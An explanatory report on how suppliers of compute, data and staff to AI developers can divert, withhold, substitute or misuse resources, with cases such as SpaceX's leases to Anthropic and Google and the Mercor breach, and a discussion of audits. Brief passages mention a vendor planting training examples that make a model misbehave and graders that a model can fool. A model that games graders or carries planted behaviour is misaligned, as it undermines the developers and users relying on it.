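# How suppliers of compute, data and staff to AI developers can divert or misuse what they provide, and how to audit them

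## What AI developers buy from outside, and what can go wrong

AI developers, the companies that train large AI models, buy much of what they need from other firms. Cloud companies rent them processors, data vendors sell them training material, and staffing firms supply workers. By 30 September 2026, for example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

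Developers see only part of what their suppliers do. The chips run in the supplier's buildings, and people the developer doesn't know write the data. A supplier can therefore deliver less than it promised, or use its access against the developer, without the invoice showing it. An audit is any check that the developer, or someone acting for it, makes to find out whether this has happened.

### Compute and hosted models

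Compute is processing capacity, and developers train large models on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. Suppliers usually sell it by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one chip for one hour. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* uses that unit to average rental prices across many clouds and marketplaces. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius charged $4.50 an hour for Nvidia's H100 chip and $9.50 for the newer B300 from 1 October 2026.

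Those are on-demand prices, but large developers mostly reserve capacity for years. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, nine of the ten leading model providers rent from the company's GPU cloud, and its customers generally sign "take-or-pay" contracts, which require them to pay for a set amount of capacity whether or not they use it. These commitments average about five years and start either on a fixed date or when CoreWeave delivers the capacity.

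Even then, the supplier does not promise that every chip will always be available. Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who keeps public notes on the industry, writes that CoreWeave guarantees exclusive access to only a share of the rented GPUs each month, perhaps 95%. On a lease of 1,000 GPUs, that would allow 50 to be unavailable without breaching the contract. The buyer cannot easily tell whether the missing GPUs are broken or running someone else's job.

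A developer that rents GPUs can run its own speed tests, and CoreWeave gives customers live readings on chips, network and storage through a monitoring system called Mission Control. But the supplier wrote that system, and the supplier's staff decide when to pull a machine for repair. They also have physical access to the disks that hold the developer's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the developer's own monitoring may not detect the copying.

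Some suppliers rent out a model along with the machine it runs on. The buyer sends text to the supplier's service, gets text back, and pays by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. A developer might use such a hosted model to grade the answers of another model in training. The buyer sees the reply and a token count, but not which weights produced the reply, what hardware they ran on, or whether the supplier kept a copy of the text.

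### Data and RL environments

Training data once consisted mostly of labels from crowd workers, who marked what was in a picture or which of two answers read better. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a speaker from the data supplier Mercor says demand moved around 2024 towards engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers who could write harder material. Mercor makes its money from supplying such experts, but buyers' spending also suggests this shift.

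Much of what these experts now produce goes into environments for reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. An RL environment is the simulated setting for such tasks, sold together with the grading rule. In an example from the newsletter ChinaTalk, a vendor builds a clone of PowerPoint and pays consultants or designers to write a scoring sheet, and the model practises making slides in the clone until they score well. For coding, vendors buy a company's old code with the bugs still in it, and the model has to find the fixes that the company's engineers made.

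Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They heard prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. A replica of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost $300,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. The supplier usually bills for what the buyer accepts. Innodata, a publicly traded data supplier, records most of the revenue in its main data business based on the quantity it delivers or the resources it uses, once the work meets the agreed conditions. Fixed fees make up a small part.

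Acceptance tests catch some bad work. A buyer can run its own model on each task and reject those the model never solves; several people interviewed by Barber and Denain wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 tries. The buyer can also look for graders that a model can fool. But the finished task does not show whether a contractor wrote it or used a large language model (LLM). "How do you make sure they're not just using LLMs?" one researcher asked. A bad task also wastes the compute used to train on it. Mechanize, which sells environments and so has an interest in the answer, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 of compute on each task during training, more than most tasks cost to buy.

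The buyer also cannot see who else has the task. Suppliers sell exclusive data to only one customer, but may sell off-the-shelf datasets and environments to anyone. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusivity multiplies the price by four or five. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 companies selling environments, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers, and believed that most of the companies sold under exclusive contracts. A firm that small is unlikely to have anyone whose job is to make sure that exclusive products stay exclusive.

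### Contract staff

Firms that sell data often supply workers as well. Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing all began by providing human labour and now offer environments too. According to Kourabi and Patel, the experts design tasks, write the expected solutions, specify how to score an attempt, and sometimes grade the model's answers. They typically work full-time or part-time for at least three months. OpenAI runs a private platform, Feather, for its contractors.

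Developers also take on engineers and other staff through intermediaries. Anthropic says in a notice on personal data that it may use outside employment agencies and "employers of record" in some countries. An employer of record signs the worker's employment contract and runs the payroll, while the client directs the work.

A staffing supplier bills for hours worked. The buyer sees the timesheet and the output, but has to infer whether the person doing the work is the one who passed the interview, whether that person also works for a competitor, and what they do with the documents they read. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the risks Anthropic disclosed to investors in October 2026 included people taking jobs under false identities to reach its secrets, and outsiders pressuring employees to share them. Companies list such risks in a prospectus whether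 or not they have encountered them, so the warning is not evidence of an actual case.

### Four kinds of failure

Diversion means sending a resource, or a copy of it, to someone other than the buyer the supplier promised it to. Withholding means delivering a resource late, delivering less than promised, or taking it back. Substitution means delivering something cheaper than what the buyer ordered and billing for the original. Misuse means gaining access by supplying a developer and using that access for a purpose the developer did not allow. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

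| Resource | Diversion | Withholding | Substitution | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and hosted models | A cloud company runs another customer's job on reserved GPUs | A cluster opens three months late | A host serves a compressed model at the full model's price | A technician copies model weights from a disk |
| Data and RL environments | A vendor sells an exclusive environment to a rival | A vendor holds back the last 2,000 tasks until the buyer pays more | A language model writes tasks billed as a doctor's work | A vendor plants examples that make the trained model misbehave |
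| Contract staff | An agency bills one client for hours its engineer spends on another | An agency pulls its graders out halfway through a project | A stand-in does the job of the person the client interviewed | A contractor passes training plans to a competitor |

Compute and data differ most in the first two columns. A GPU can do only so much work in an hour, so a supplier that diverts GPU time leaves the buyer with less, and the buyer could in principle measure the shortfall. When a vendor resells a dataset, the first buyer still has every row, and the damage appears elsewhere, perhaps as a rival's model that has become good at the same tasks.

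The supplier's incentive differs too. A one-year H100 contract cost $2.35 per GPU-hour in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and Nebius was charging $4.50 on demand by October. If a supplier had leased out 1,000 H100s at the first price and openly cancelled the lease to rent them at the second, it would gain $2.15 per GPU-hour, or about $1.5 million in a 30-day month. If it secretly moved the machines to a new customer and kept billing the first, it would gain the full $4.50, or about $3.2 million. These figures are rough because the two prices come from different sellers and different kinds of contract. The gains may well be larger for other chips. H200 rental prices had risen 160% since January 2026, compared with 35% for the H100, according to Andreessen Horowitz figures reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

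A data vendor can gain from reselling an exclusive product even when prices have not risen. ChinaTalk points out that once a vendor has made and sold a product, another sale costs it almost nothing. Environments also lose value as models improve, so the vendor has reason to sell quickly. At the current premium for exclusivity, each secret resale of an exclusive environment at the ordinary price brings in another 20–25% of what the exclusive buyer paid.

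The same supplier can handle both resources that are used up and information that can be copied. A company that rents out computers can copy the model weights on its disks as easily as it could copy a dataset. An hour of a contractor's time is lost to the developer once someone else has used it, but the contractor takes what they learned in that hour to the next client.

### Breach, lawful harm and carelessness

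Some of this conduct harms the buyer without breaching a contract. A vendor that sells an exclusive environment twice is in breach, but selling an off-the-shelf one to the buyer's closest rival is ordinary business. Even a vendor that honours exclusivity can avoid its old mistakes when it builds a similar environment for the next customer, so competitors get some of what the first developer paid for.

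Compute contracts can also leave a developer without the capacity it expected. If the term starts only on delivery, a late cluster may cost the supplier revenue without putting it in breach. Either side can end SpaceX's lease of computing capacity to Anthropic on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic has told investors its big cloud suppliers make competing models and might favour their own products in pricing or in access to computing capacity.

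A change of ownership can make a supplier riskier to buy from, even without any misconduct. When Meta absorbed most of Scale AI, then one of the largest data contractors, several other developers largely stopped buying from it. Kourabi and Patel attribute this to the developers' wish to keep Meta from learning which data they wanted most. An audit of Scale's past conduct would not have settled that worry, because it concerned what Meta would be able to see as the new owner.

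Suppliers can also cause harm through carelessness. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes how hackers reached Mercor's files through a compromised software library. The supplier gains nothing from such a lapse, but it may have broken a promise about security, and if it serves several competing developers, it can expose all of them at once.

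The buyer's options depend on these distinctions. An audit can uncover a breach, and a review of the supplier's security may catch carelessness before an outsider does. The buyer's main protection against lawful harm is a different contract or a second supplier. However, the same observation often fits all three. Fifty missing GPUs could mean a secret resale, a botched repair, or an outage within the agreed allowance.

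### How good is an audit?

An audit's power is the probability that it flags a cheating supplier, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags an honest one.

Suppose 10 of 100 suppliers cheat, and an audit catches 80% of cheats but also wrongly flags 5% of honest firms. On average, it flags 8 cheats and 4.5 honest firms, so more than a third of the flagged suppliers have done nothing wrong. If only 2 suppliers cheat, the same audit flags an average of 1.6 cheats and 4.9 honest firms, so about three-quarters of the flagged suppliers are honest. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate further, but is seldom enough on its own to justify ending a contract.

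An audit's chance of detecting cheating also depends on how much the supplier cheats. Counting the available GPUs would expose a supplier that diverts 200 out of 1,000, but would reveal little about one that diverts 20 if the contract allows 50 to be out of service.

Case reports can show that a failure happened and how it was discovered, but not how common it is. Field tests can estimate how common it is among the live services tested, but usually don't show why it happens. Experiments can measure how well an audit catches cheating that the researchers planted. Researchers can also use theory to calculate how often to audit and how large a penalty to set, provided that suppliers behave as the model assumes.

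## Reported cases: compute withheld or reassigned

SpaceX's lease of compute to Anthropic is the best-documented case of a supplier with the right to take compute back, because both companies sold shares to the public in 2026 and had to describe the deal to investors. SpaceX, a rocket company, became a rival of Anthropic in February 2026 when it absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer. That gave it the Grok models, which compete with Anthropic's Claude, and two data centres, Colossus and Colossus II. As of mid-November 2026, there was no report that either side had given notice to end the lease.

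### The SpaceX lease to Anthropic

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, a Memphis site with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. By then, SpaceX had moved Grok's training to Colossus II, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. Anthropic immediately used the new capacity to raise its customers' usage limits for Claude.

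SpaceX published the price on 20 May, in the first public version of its share prospectus. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or about $45 billion over three years, with a lower fee in May and June while SpaceX brought the capacity online. But according to the passage of the filing that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes, either party can terminate on 90 days' notice. The passage includes no minimum term.

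About a week later, Musk gave a different account on X. He called the deal a 180-day lease that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice, and wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. He added that SpaceX might need the compute back if supply became "super tight". The Next Web took him to mean that notice could begin only after the 180 days, which would have protected Anthropic's access for about nine months.

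SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, mostly clears this up. It allows either side to give 90 days' notice after an initial three months. That adds up to about 180 days, so Musk was probably describing the earliest date either side could leave. The amendment also puts the capacity at about 325,000 GPUs across both sites.

Under those terms, either company could have given notice from about August. Instead they amended and extended the agreements. Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, puts the spending at up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029. The monthly bill reaches about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that neither side can cancel before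 January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. After those dates, either side can again cancel with 90 days' notice.

| Account of the lease | Before either side may give notice | Earliest end |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's first public filing, 20 May | No minimum mentioned | 90 days after notice |
| Musk's posts in late May, as The Next Web read them | 180 days | About nine months after the start |
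| SpaceX's amended filing, 1 June | Three months | Early November 2026 |
| Anthropic's filing, 26 October | Until January or March 2027 | April to June 2027 |

Musk also said that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*). The press release did not include this right, and Roytburg could not establish whether the contract does. SpaceX's summary of the agreements in the June filing includes the 90-day right but no condition about harm.

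If the harm clause exists, it matters most during the months when neither side can cancel. After that, SpaceX can leave for any reason, and the clause would only let it leave faster. Musk's wording doesn't specify what counts as harm or who decides, which is awkward because the company making the claim sells a competing model. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years. He worried more about Musk changing his mind than about the clause.

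SpaceX has told regulators that it could easily replace Anthropic as a compute customer. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission had asked why SpaceX was not publishing its contracts with Anthropic. In a letter of 1 June, quoted by the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, SpaceX replied that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier compute was scarce, and that it could also use the chips for its own models.

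Google's lease gives a rough idea of what another customer might pay. Fortune (2026) reports that Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs. That is about $8,400 per GPU, compared with about $3,800 under Anthropic's June terms. If SpaceX could re-let all 325,000 of Anthropic's GPUs at Google's price, it would earn about $1.5 billion more a month. The true figure is probably much lower, since SpaceX built Colossus 1 in 2024 and Google may be getting newer chips.

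A supplier with an alternative like that can profit from it without evicting anyone, by mentioning the notice period when the two sides next discuss the price. Anthropic's monthly bill rose about two and a half times between the June and October filings, but Anthropic was also buying more capacity. An outsider can't tell whether the price per GPU went up without knowing how many GPUs the new bill covers.

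### Google's remedy for late delivery

Google signed its contract with SpaceX on 5 June 2026. The fee, payable from October 2026 through June 2029, totals about $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Google negotiated terms that set the number of GPUs, a delivery date and a consequence for missing it, none of which appear in SpaceX's summary of the Anthropic lease.

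A Reuters report on Hiru News quotes the terms from the securities filing. SpaceX had to provide the agreed 110,000 GPUs by 30 September, with a further month to make up any shortfall. If it was still short after that, Google could terminate the contract immediately, or keep the GPUs it had received and pay proportionally less. For example, if SpaceX delivered 88,000 GPUs, Google could pay $736 million a month instead of $920 million.

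That remedy saves Google from paying for chips it never got, but the disclosed terms do not compensate it for a training run that starts two months late. The threat of termination gives more protection, at least to a buyer that can get compute elsewhere, and Google runs one of the largest clouds in the world. A developer that was short of compute when it signed might have to accept the partial delivery.

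Google's protection against late delivery also does little to secure the capacity after delivery. Either party may end the agreement on 90 days' notice after 31 December, so SpaceX could withdraw by the end of March 2027. Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, reports that Musk said in late November that Google wanted to rent more. His statement makes a serious breakdown over delivery less likely, but it comes from the seller and does not establish that SpaceX met the September count.

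A firm deadline for one customer can put another customer's capacity at risk. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, wrote that after signing with Google, SpaceX could build enough new capacity in time, miss the deadline, or serve Google with GPUs already leased to Anthropic. The newsletter raised the last option as a hypothetical and argued that SpaceX would have to disclose it as a material change to an important contract.

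Disclosure would be a weak safeguard for Anthropic. SpaceX would decide whether the change was material, and moving a few thousand GPUs for a few weeks might not be. In the 1 June filing, SpaceX told investors that it had enough capacity for its own models and its obligations to Anthropic, and it signed the Google contract four days later.

### Moving GPUs between cloud customers

SpaceX's two tenants are very large, and each can afford lawyers who insist on dates and counts. Smaller customers are in a weaker position. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in April 2026 that Microsoft and other cloud companies were moving GPUs away from smaller customers to their own teams and large buyers. Something similar happened in early 2023, during the rush for GPUs after ChatGPT's release.

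Whether a cloud may reassign a smaller customer's GPUs depends on what that customer bought. A customer that rents by the hour usually has no right to future hours, so the cloud can give the GPU to someone else. The cloud can also decline to renew a reservation when it expires. But if it moves a GPU in the middle of a reservation, it is diverting capacity the customer is paying for, unless the contract permits the move.

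An outage allowance like CoreWeave's could hide a lot of diversion across a whole cloud. Suppose a cloud has leased out 100,000 GPUs and guarantees each customer 95% of what it reserved. If all the GPUs are working, the cloud could run other people's jobs on 5,000 of them at any one time and still meet every guarantee. At Nebius's October price for an H100, those 5,000 GPUs would bring in about $16 million in a 30-day month.

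Cloud providers also have a legitimate technical reason to favour large buyers. A training run needs thousands of GPUs close together on a fast network, and a data centre full of scattered small leases cannot host one. Clearing out small tenants may be the only way to make room, so the pattern The Information described can arise without any provider breaking a promise.

### What a competing host could learn

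Other Anthropic compute suppliers besides SpaceX also have their own models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's investors, competitors and customers as well as its suppliers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic warned investors about favouritism in who gets chips. A competing supplier might also learn something from the work that runs on its chips.

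A compute host could learn a fair amount about a rival that uses its machines without opening any of the rival's files. The host pays the electricity bill and runs the network, so it knows how hard the machines are working and how much data moves between them. It could distinguish training from serving because a large training run keeps thousands of GPUs working in step for weeks, while the load from serving customers rises and falls with the working day. The host could use these patterns to estimate how fast the rival's usage was growing and roughly when its next model would be ready.

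The host could also estimate the size of the training run. Suppose it sees 100,000 H100s running at full load for 60 days. If each does about 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run takes about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Even a rough estimate like this would be useful to a competitor months before the model comes out.

Engineering methods might leak too. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had problems with network delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. A tenant that got Colossus 1 to work well would have solved problems that SpaceX had not, and SpaceX's network records might contain clues to how.

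Staff with physical or administrative access could also copy the model weights or the text that customers send to the model. Encrypted memory and attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of what is running on it, can reduce this risk, but they don't hide electricity use.

The public descriptions of the contracts deal with ownership. According to SpaceX's filing, Anthropic keeps all rights in its content, models and data, and Google has the same term. This would help Anthropic in court if it could prove that SpaceX had copied something, but it does not stop SpaceX from monitoring how much power a model draws. In its summary of the Anthropic agreements, SpaceX gives no terms on isolation, such as which of its employees may reach the machines, what records it keeps of their access, or whether the Grok team may see usage figures. The contracts may well cover all of this. SpaceX argued to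 the SEC that it did not have to publish them, partly because its business does not substantially depend on a deal that either side can leave in 90 days.

SpaceX has openly negotiated for access to customers' data. In April 2026 it agreed to supply compute to Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, and obtained an option to buy the company for $60 billion in shares. In a filing, SpaceX told investors that Cursor's work with programmers generates valuable data, including prompts and successive versions of code, and that it expects that access to this data will improve Grok. Cursor agreed to the collaboration, so this is not misuse, but it shows how much a compute supplier with its own models may value a customer's data.

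The arrangement creates a risk of this kind of misuse, but none of the reports on SpaceX by Roytburg, The Next Web and Infobae alleges that it has inspected Anthropic's work or used that work for Grok. All three discuss the danger that SpaceX will take its capacity back. The lack of allegations is only mildly reassuring, because Anthropic would notice missing GPUs long before it noticed that someone had been reading a power meter.

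### The suppliers' case

SpaceX can fairly say it was open about this. It told investors in its prospectus that the lease still permits "reallocation of that capacity for our own internal initiatives", and Musk wrote publicly that he had told Anthropic the same. He also promised "a reasonable off-ramp". A supplier breaks no promise if it discloses such a right, negotiates it with a well-advised buyer and then gives the agreed notice.

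Without that right, SpaceX might have offered less compute for rent. It was struggling to use its large data centre, which its own model did not fill. Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, estimated Grok's revenue at under $1 billion a year, against more than $40 billion for Anthropic. But SpaceX expected to train bigger models later. An owner in that position may be willing to rent out its spare machines for six months but not for five years.

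The short term of the SpaceX lease also gives Anthropic the freedom to leave. Most of Anthropic's other large contracts bind it whether or not it needs the capacity. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes The Wall Street Journal's count of what Anthropic must pay "regardless of actual usage": $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft. The SpaceX lease is the one Anthropic could drop if demand for Claude fell or a better option came along. Anthropic is already leasing chips directly and placing them in data centres that partners run for it.

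SpaceX would also risk about a third of its revenue by ending the lease, though it may be right that it could find another tenant quickly. One unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of its revenue, about $5 billion, in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg has reported that this customer is Anthropic.

However, the right to leave gives SpaceX more leverage than it gives Anthropic while compute is scarce. If SpaceX left, Anthropic would have 90 days to find several hundred thousand GPUs in a market that is short of them, whereas SpaceX could more easily replace Anthropic with another tenant. The advantage would shift to Anthropic if compute became plentiful.

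### Telling diversion from scarcity

Showing that a supplier diverted compute requires knowing what it promised, what it delivered, and where the missing chips went. Securities filings disclose part of what was promised, and the buyer may be able to measure what was delivered. Usually only the supplier has a good record of where the missing chips went, and a reporter can get that information only through a leak or an employee willing to talk.

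Revenue figures can't show whether SpaceX delivered all the GPUs it billed for, because a supplier that delivered too few and billed for all of them would report the same revenue. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that SpaceX's largest customer paid about $1.68 billion a month in the third quarter. That is between the June and October rates, which is consistent with SpaceX adding capacity on schedule but doesn't confirm it.

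Outsiders can at least check whether a supplier has promised more computing power than it owns. In June SpaceX reported about 1 gigawatt (GW) of computing power across its two sites. Colossus 1 uses about 0.3 GW of that. The two leases covered about 215,000 GPUs beyond those at Colossus 1, and if each needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling, they use another 0.43 GW. That leaves roughly a quarter of a gigawatt for Grok, so there is no sign in the June figures that SpaceX had leased the same chips twice.

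By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay about $1.85 billion a month more than in June. At Google's price per GPU, that would rent about 220,000 more GPUs and bring the leases to nearly 1.2 GW, not counting any compute for Grok. SpaceX could meet these commitments only by building more capacity, which it was doing. Comparing leases with capacity would catch gross overselling if the supplier published an up-to-date capacity figure, but it would miss a cloud provider that reassigned 2% of its GPUs.

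Press reports have the opposite weakness, since they can reveal a decision but seldom the contract behind it. On 11 November an account on X posted what it called a summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts. According to the summary, the SpaceX lease would not run past mid-2027. Infobae reports that neither company confirmed it. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Even if the summary was accurate, it described a lease ending on terms both sides had signed.

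The Information's report is the better evidence that cloud providers reassign GPUs when supplies run short. Proving that any of them diverted reserved capacity would also require a customer's contract and a log of the GPUs the customer could actually use during the weeks in question.

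## Reported cases: training data leaked, resold or of doubtful origin

A developer usually learns from a hacker, a reporter or the supplier that training data has been copied, whereas it may notice missing GPUs itself. In the best-known case, in March 2026, hackers broke into Mercor, which supplies data to several competing developers.

### The Mercor breach

According to The Next Web, the attack started outside Mercor, when a hacking group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security holes. This gave the group the credentials of a programmer who maintains LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. The group then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python packages.

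The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. Programmers download LiteLLM about 97 million times a month, or about 90,000 times every 40 minutes if the rate is even. One version ran its malware when a program loaded LiteLLM, and the other ran it whenever Python started. Both collected passwords, access keys and cloud credentials and sent them to the hackers. A company that had set its systems to use a specific version of LiteLLM chosen before the attack, instead of automatically fetching the newest one, would have avoided the malware.

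Accounts differ on the dates. TechInformed cites the security company Datadog, which puts the Trivy attack on 19 March and the LiteLLM attack on 24 March. The Next Web gives 27 March for LiteLLM, but Datadog says the hackers attacked a different package, Telnyx, that day. The hackers reportedly entered Mercor's systems with a stolen credential for Tailscale, a private-network service, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). The LiteLLM malware was built to collect such credentials.

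On 30 March, a group using the name Lapsus$ claimed to have taken 4 terabytes of data from Mercor. The group said this included 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. Nearly three-quarters of the claimed data concerned the people Mercor had interviewed, and none of the three categories is clients' training data.

The size of a leak is a poor guide to the damage, though. A competitor would learn more from the instructions that tell experts how to score a model's answers, which might run to a few pages, than from a terabyte of job interviews. The samples that Lapsus$ posted referred to workplace chat messages from Slack and to what looked like support tickets, either of which could contain details of clients' projects.

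The hackers put the data up for sale. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports an alleged price of $1 million for non-exclusive use, which is less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day. The price may have been low because the hackers expected to sell many copies, or because they had little that a developer would want. Kannegieter says it is unclear how much of the data was finished training material.

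Mercor confirmed much less than the hackers claimed. It said in a statement, reported in The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, that it was one of thousands of companies affected. It told Fortune (2026) that an outside firm was looking into the incident. It would not comment on any link to the Lapsus$ claims, or on the possible theft of data belonging to customers or contractors. Fortune said reports that the breach had exposed clients' datasets were unconfirmed. It is also uncertain who was behind the theft. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* says the evidence points to TeamPCP, despite the Lapsus$ name.

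Two sources told WIRED that Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely after the data breach (reposted as *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach*, 2026). According to Benzinga, OpenAI continued its projects while it checked whether the breach had exposed its training data, and said its users' data was safe. Anthropic was also reviewing its exposure, according to GRC Report, but had not commented publicly when The Next Web wrote about the breach in early April.

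Meta's pause is weak evidence that the hackers got its data, because a cautious client would stop sending new files until it knew whether its data had been taken. Clients could check their own systems, but they had to rely largely on Mercor's investigation because Mercor held the records of who had opened which project folder.

Nothing in these reports suggests that Mercor misused its clients' data, though workers have sued it over their personal information. A leak could still have much the same result as a secret sale, since either could give a competitor the developer's grading instructions.

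### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta bought about half of Scale AI for $14 billion, according to AI Compendium (2025). Buteau writes in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* that rival developers worried about leaks of strategy and technical detail. Buteau also cites a Reuters report that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave because of the deal.

A data supplier learns a good deal about a developer's strategy just from the orders it receives. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which a developer runs experiments, finds what its model still can't do, and asks the supplier for data to fill the gap. The orders therefore form a list of the model's weaknesses, roughly in the developer's order of priority. A supplier could pass that list on to its owner without copying any training examples.

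The departing customers could switch to other suppliers, such as Mercor. Its annualised revenue rose from $100 million to $500 million in the six months to September 2025, a period that includes the Meta deal. Some of that growth probably came from Scale's former customers, but demand for expert data was rising quickly anyway.

Moving to another supplier protected those customers from Meta, but often left them sharing a supplier with other competitors. Contrary Research says that Surge AI, another large data company, has contracts with most of the highest-valued AI developers. Dagher cites an industry count in which four US companies hold more than 75% of the market. A developer can avoid sharing by building its own data team, and one founder told Barber and Denain that developers were doing "substantially more" of this. Developers that do so avoid paying the supplier's margin and keep their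 training priorities private.

### Documents left open to the public

Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale kept project documents for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters viewed 85 of the documents, which ran to thousands of pages and included some marked confidential. Scale said it would investigate, and it turned off public sharing.

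Surge had similar trouble a month later. The encyclopedia article *Surge AI* cites a report in Inc. that the company had left public an internal document on AI safety. It also cites a Business Insider report on a leaked list of websites workers could and couldn't use to improve Anthropic's chatbot. A competitor could learn from such a list which sources Anthropic trusted and which it avoided, perhaps for legal reasons.

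Carelessness of this kind is unusually easy to check for. A developer can collect the links that a supplier sends to its workers and try to open each one in a browser that isn't logged in. Any page that loads is exposed, even if nobody else has found it. But this test would not have caught the Mercor breach, because those hackers had valid credentials.

### Sales to Chinese developers

The evidence that data suppliers sell to their clients' competitors is much stronger, because many do so openly and legally. The most disputed sales are to Chinese developers. Forbes reported on 5 August 2026 that US suppliers to OpenAI and Anthropic also sold to leading Chinese AI companies. According to *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a summary in the magazine's Bosnian edition (Forbes BiH), Forbes obtained documents connecting four US suppliers with buyers including Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and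 ByteDance.

Forbes put the trade at about $500 million a year across the six largest Chinese developers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) says that two entrepreneurs told Forbes they had heard this figure from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The executives would know what their own companies spent, but they would have had to estimate the spending of the other four.

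Later articles repeat the estimate without adding evidence, and Dagher gives it as "over $500 million". The estimate covers data labelling in general, and Forbes gave no separate figure for RL environments.

The figures for individual suppliers account for only part of the total.

| Supplier | Reported business with Chinese developers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | About 2% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026; software-engineering environments sold to Alibaba | Forbes for the share; data seen by ChinaTalk for the sale |
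| AfterQuery | At least $50 million in recurring revenue, or about half its total | Forbes; ChinaTalk |
| Surge AI | Tencent, Moonshot AI and Z.ai named as customers; no amount | Forbes; SemiAnalysis |
| Turing | Named as a supplier; no amount | Forbes; ChinaTalk |
| Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint, Invisible | Named in connection with work for Chinese developers; no amount | ChinaTalk |

*The $500M Side Door*, a Roko's Basilisk newsletter article about the Forbes investigation, puts Mercor's gross revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million. Mercor's Chinese sales in the second quarter can't have been much more than $12 million, or about $50 million a year. Adding AfterQuery's $50 million brings the total to about $100 million. If the $500 million estimate is right, the other $400 million went to Surge, Turing and smaller companies. That is possible, but no published figures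 confirm it.

However, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who visited most of the leading Chinese developers in spring 2026, found that they tended to build RL data themselves, according to bayesiansapien's (2026) notes on the visit. Lambert was describing a poor domestic data industry, so the developers may also have bought data from abroad. Even so, his account makes it less likely that most of their RL environments came from US suppliers.

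ChinaTalk's 11 November investigation named nine suppliers. EconoTimes notes that the evidence varied by company and does not show that all nine sold environments. The best-supported sale is Mercor's to Alibaba. ChinaTalk saw data on it, and Forbes had already described messages that suggested an Alibaba employee had made purchases, without saying what the purchases were for.

In a September guide, Mercor reported that its specialists had written 1,928 tasks to train Qwen3.5, a model made by Alibaba, in such environments, and that the model's success rate on 480 separate test tasks rose from 16% to 27%. At the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain heard, that many tasks would cost about $400,000 to $4 million. The guide does not say that Alibaba bought the tasks, and anyone can download and train many of the Qwen models.

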